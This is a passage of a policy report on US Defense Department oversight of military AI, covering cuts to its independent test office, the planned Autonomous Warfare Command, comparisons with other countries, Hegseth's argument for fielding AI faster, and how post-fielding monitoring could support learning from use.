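The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges weapons independently of the people who buy them. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. A later budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The effect of the 2025 cut on AI work is hard to isolate because the office also oversees the testing of ships, aircraft and missiles. The services' own test agencies still run the trials, while the central office checks whether those trials were realistic and writes the common rules. Its work on AI in service includes setting standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding and extending the manual on operational testing to generative AI. A smaller staff can still do both, but it will have less time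 to notice when a service collects poor data.

There was a case for reforming how the department tests weapons. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025 for updating testing policies, partly so that troops would get new weapons sooner. GAO evidently thought better testing and faster delivery were compatible. Cutting the office saves money and may remove some delays, but it doesn't by itself improve testing.

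### A new command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its initial capability. The earlier deadlines cover guidance to the armed forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress about the command's powers and the nomination of a commander. None of the deadlines Vincent lists concerns testing, monitoring or the power to withdraw a weapon.

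These may follow, since the command barely exists yet. But planners would do well to settle early whether it should both monitor drones and keep their use within approved limits. Directive 3000.09 assigns the first duty to the service that owns a weapon and the second to the combatant commander. The new command could hold both if it buys drones and directs their use. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and the memo mentions powers over acquisition.

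That arrangement could speed up corrections, because the officer who hears that a drone is attacking tractors could also order the repair. But the command would also be judging its own purchases, and a commander who has just bought 10,000 drones may be slow to conclude that they don't work. The Patriot programme's own staff and contractor similarly judged Patriot's success in 1991. The command would need an outside check, but the office best placed to provide one has lost about half its staff.

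According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Depending on which authorities the secretary delegates, the command might begin work before Congress has decided who oversees it.

### Evidence from other countries

The American audits exist largely because Congress has its own audit office and the Pentagon has an inspector general. There is much less evidence on other armed forces, so a comparison would mostly make the countries that publish least look better.

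In Britain, the yearly statements of ethical assurance under JSP 936 go to a senior official within the ministry. They could show important facts, such as how many projects have set the compulsory performance targets and how many have measured a system against them in service. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, could seek the same information from outside the ministry. The public record does show that the major organisations have appointed their Responsible AI Senior Officers, but this, like appointing leads in the United States, is among the easiest duties to carry out and verify.

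The Indian, Chinese and Russian documents compared earlier contain no results from systems in service. Showing that anyone applies India's criteria would require a report on how a fielded system scored against them. This doesn't establish that these forces neglect monitoring, because they may do it well in secret.

### The case for speed

In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued for moving faster. He said that staffing and committee cycles that take months and years were unacceptable, that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

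This position has some merit. A system that protects a base saves nobody while it is waiting for approval, and the people who die in the meantime are not counted in reports on AI errors. Trials also imitate war poorly, because testers can't invent every disguise an enemy will try and soldiers in an exercise don't behave as they do under fire. If some faults appear only in use, an army that fields a system sooner will find and correct them sooner.

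An example shows when this works. Suppose new software for a base's air defences would save two lives a month, but has a fault that kills one person a month. Another six months of trials would reveal the fault, and engineers would correct it before fielding. The table compares the results over two years.

| Choice | Lives saved by the software | Deaths from the fault | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
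| Wait six months for the trials | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Field now, and find and correct the fault in two months | 48 | 2 | 46 |
| Field now, and never find the fault | 48 | 24 | 24 |

Fielding at once is the best choice if the unit finds the fault quickly and the worst if nobody finds it. The two policies do equally well if the fault lasts a year. If the trials would have missed the fault, as testers did with the clothing pattern in Kwik's story, waiting achieves nothing and the case for speed is stronger. But the number of lives saved then depends even more on what happens after fielding, because only use can reveal the fault.

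The example treats every death alike and assumes that someone counts them all. In a real war, the software protects soldiers in the force that fields it, while the people it kills by mistake may be civilians in places that nobody from that force will visit. Commanders would see most of the benefit and only part of the harm, so early fielding could look better to them than it was.

Experience suggests that armies can learn from using a system. Maven's vision models, for example, were retrained during the war in Ukraine, but this depended on staff who had noticed the poor results and could gather new images. Patriot was in heavy use throughout the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army learned slowly because it lacked good records.

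### Is the monitoring in place?

Hegseth complains about steps that come before fielding, but much of the monitoring comes afterwards and need not delay anything. A force can give a new model to its analysts today and start checking a random sample of the labels tomorrow. The checks would slow the force down only if the results were bad enough to require action, which by the argument's own logic is when learning from use should be useful. According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan similarly presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption.

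Some of what this requires does exist. Officials on seven of the ten projects expected continuous monitoring, nine organisations had at least begun to set up oversight bodies, and the council is meeting again. Classified programmes may also have better arrangements than officials can discuss in public, although the Marine Corps response about missing tools suggests that secrecy sometimes makes monitoring harder.

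However, the Pentagon now has less capacity to use these arrangements. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff fell from 40 to nine, was one of the few places collecting ground truth about mistaken strikes. The test director's office has lost people who could judge whether the services collect the right data, and the Responsible AI Division has too few people to help the services collect it. Each cut might be defensible alone, if another office took over the work. But the Pentagon made the cuts in the same two years that it set out to field AI faster, and a force that plans to learn from use needs more checking during such a period.

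Public evidence suggests that the monitoring that would justify faster fielding is at best partly in place. One remedy is to field systems more slowly. Another is to plan the monitoring in advance. Before a unit receives a new system or model, its programme office could name the people who will check outcomes, state how many outcomes they will check each week, and say who must act on the results. If the office couldn't provide those details, it would know before anyone relied on the system that faults were likely to go unnoticed.
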